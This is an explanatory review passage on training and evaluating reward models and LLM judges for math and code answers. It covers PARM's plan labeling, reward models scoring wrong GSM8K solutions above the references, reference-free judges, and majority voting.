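An automatic checker can't grade some useful text, such as a plan for solving a problem. *PARM* (Fan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) instead labels plans by their results. For each GSM8K training problem, one model wrote ten plans and another turned each plan into ten programs. *PARM* counts a plan as good if at least one of its programs prints the right answer, and pairs good plans with bad ones. The labeling rule is lenient, since a flawed plan that leads to a right answer 10% of the time has a 65% chance of being called good.

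The team trained two versions of a Skywork process reward model, one on 9,318 pairs of plans and the other on 46,582 pairs of programs. On the test problems, each version chose the best of 32 candidates. Accuracy rose from 92.7% to 93.1% with the program version alone, to 94.5% with the plan version alone and to 96.3% with both. Judging plans, which no program can check directly, therefore helped more than judging programs.

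Fan and colleagues don't report how well the Skywork model would have chosen answers on GSM8K without the new pairs. They do make that comparison on optimization problems, such as scheduling and allocating resources, where the pairs helped less. Accuracy rose from 44% to 50% on one set of 100 problems and by one or two points on two other sets. On the smallest set, with 19 problems, it fell from 16% to 11%, a difference of one problem.

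### Wrong solutions that outscore the reference

A general reward model can score math solutions without this preparation, but it may score them badly. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) had policies solve the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and compared each solution's score with the reference solution's score. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model scored a wrong solution above the reference on more than 12% of the problems.

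That percentage is hard to interpret because the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, got most problems right, so the reward model had few chances to make this mistake. The published counts allow a more informative calculation.

| Reward model | Wrong solution above reference, share of all problems | Share of wrong solutions scored above reference | Share of right solutions scored above reference |
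|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 12.2% | 67% | 97% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 27B | 5.2% | 32% | 49% |
| URM, 8B | 3.4% | 20% | 33% |
| Nemotron Reward, 70B | 3.3% | 20% | 63% |

The first Skywork model preferred two thirds of the wrong solutions to the reference, which is worse than guessing, but it preferred nearly all the correct ones too. The GSM8K references are short and written by people, so the model seems to strongly prefer the way language models write. The same problem made RewardBench's math pairs misleading, except that here the style counts against the reference. In best-of-N, one policy writes all the candidates, so this bias would matter much less.

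The gap between the last two columns is therefore a better guide to whether a reward model can recognize a correct solution. It is 30 points for the first Skywork model, 17 for its successor and 43 for Nemotron. By this measure the second Skywork model was no better at judging math, although its headline error rate was less than half as high. Both Skywork gaps are small for grade-school problems, and nearly half of the Skywork mixture was Magpie math and code pairs, so including many such pairs doesn't guarantee that a reward model will judge math well.

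### Training on math problems without showing the answers

*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, published in March 2026, compares several ways to reward math answers without a reference answer. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning. It trained on 3,000 problems whose answers a rule-based checker can't reliably match. Some runs used ordinary reward models, which output a score directly. Others used a language model judge that wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. The table shows average accuracy on five math contests and on a set of physics problems.

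| Source of the reward | Contests | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Athene-RM-8B, a general reward model | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, a general reward model | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a math reward model | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 41.9 | 16.5 |
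| Qwen3-32B trained as judge | 43.4 | 18.8 |

None of the ordinary reward models helped much, and Athene made the policy worse. AceMath-7B-RM specializes in math and can recognize many right answers that rule-based checkers reject, but it had no real advantage over Skywork.

The judges are mostly larger than the reward models, but size can't explain the whole difference. Qwen3-1.7B, judging answers from a copy of itself, produced a better policy than reward models more than four times its size. Writing out a judgment wasn't enough, since the Llama judge did that and still did no better than the ordinary reward models. The successful judges could all reason at length about math, which fits the earlier finding that a model's skill at judging math comes largely from its skill at doing math.

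The last row is the paper's own method. For each problem, the policy to be trained generated 16 answers, and GPT-OSS-120B marked each one right or wrong. Qwen3-32B then learned to give the same verdicts through reinforcement learning on a balanced set of 18,774 examples. The paper calls this on-policy reward modeling because the judge trains on answers from the policy it will later score. According to the paper, judges trained on other models' answers gave less accurate rewards. The examples are single answers with verdicts, so even here the correctness data weren't comparison pairs.

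This extra training raised the contest average by 1.5 points over the same model without it, but most of the gain comes from one contest, HMMT 2024. Many of the scores on that contest are exact multiples of one thirtieth, as if they came from a single attempt at 30 problems instead of the stated average of 16 attempts. Without HMMT 2024, the trained judge's lead shrinks to 0.3 points. Its 2.3-point lead in physics is more convincing.

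Seeing reference answers made little difference to a strong judge. With a version of the judge trained with access to them, the policy reached 43.2, about the same as without them. With the Math-Verify library as checker, it reached only 35.7. Math-Verify did better on a second set of 3,000 problems with answers that are easy to check, reaching 39.6 compared with 37.3 for the Skywork reward model. The judge scored highest on that set, at 41.2, without seeing a reference.

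### Majority votes

A majority vote on the final answer is the simplest alternative and needs no scoring model. It beat a general Skywork reward model in *AceMath*'s test, so any claim that a reward model helps in best-of-N on math should include this comparison, which is missing from the PARM results.

A vote works only if right answers agree with each other more than wrong ones do. Suppose five of eight solutions leave out the tax on a shirt and get 30 dollars, and three include it and get 33. The vote returns 30, while a reward model that detected the missing step could still choose 33. Votes also need short answers that a program can match, and two correct proofs or good explanations rarely use the same words. A vote can compare programs by their outputs, but the flower problem shows how that can hide the hardest cases.

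A model can also read all the solutions and write its own final answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* trains one model to write both the solutions and the final answer, in a method called ParaGator. Writing the solutions earns a reward if any solution in the group is right, which encourages the model to try different approaches. Writing the final answer earns a reward only if that answer is right. Developers need checkable problems only to train the model, and they never need a reward model trained on pairs. The paper reports better results than earlier methods of this kind on competition math and science problems.

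### A general reward model or a specialized one

For code, the evidence favors a specialized reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2 was a poor reward for training a policy to write programs, and training it on about 50,000 pairs from well-tested problems made it a good one. But its RM-Bench scores outside code didn't drop, so a developer might get the same benefit by adding such pairs to a general reward model's training data, without maintaining a separate model for code. Training a chat policy with CodeScaler would test this.

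For math, a strong model used as a judge did better than either a general or a specialized reward model, and most of its advantage required no correctness data. However, a judge that reasons in writing about every answer takes far more computation than a model that reads the answer once and outputs a number. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* concludes that the judge should be clearly more capable than the policy, which is easy to arrange for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy but impossible for a developer's strongest model. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own answers, it gained 3.6 points, less than half of what it gained from the trained 32-billion-parameter judge.

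The case for correctness pairs is therefore stronger when developers need a small, fast scorer or have no more capable model to act as judge. The evidence is also better for code than for math, but this is partly because the experiments differ. Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler only with unit tests and other reward models that output a score, so a judge that reasons about each program might beat it too.
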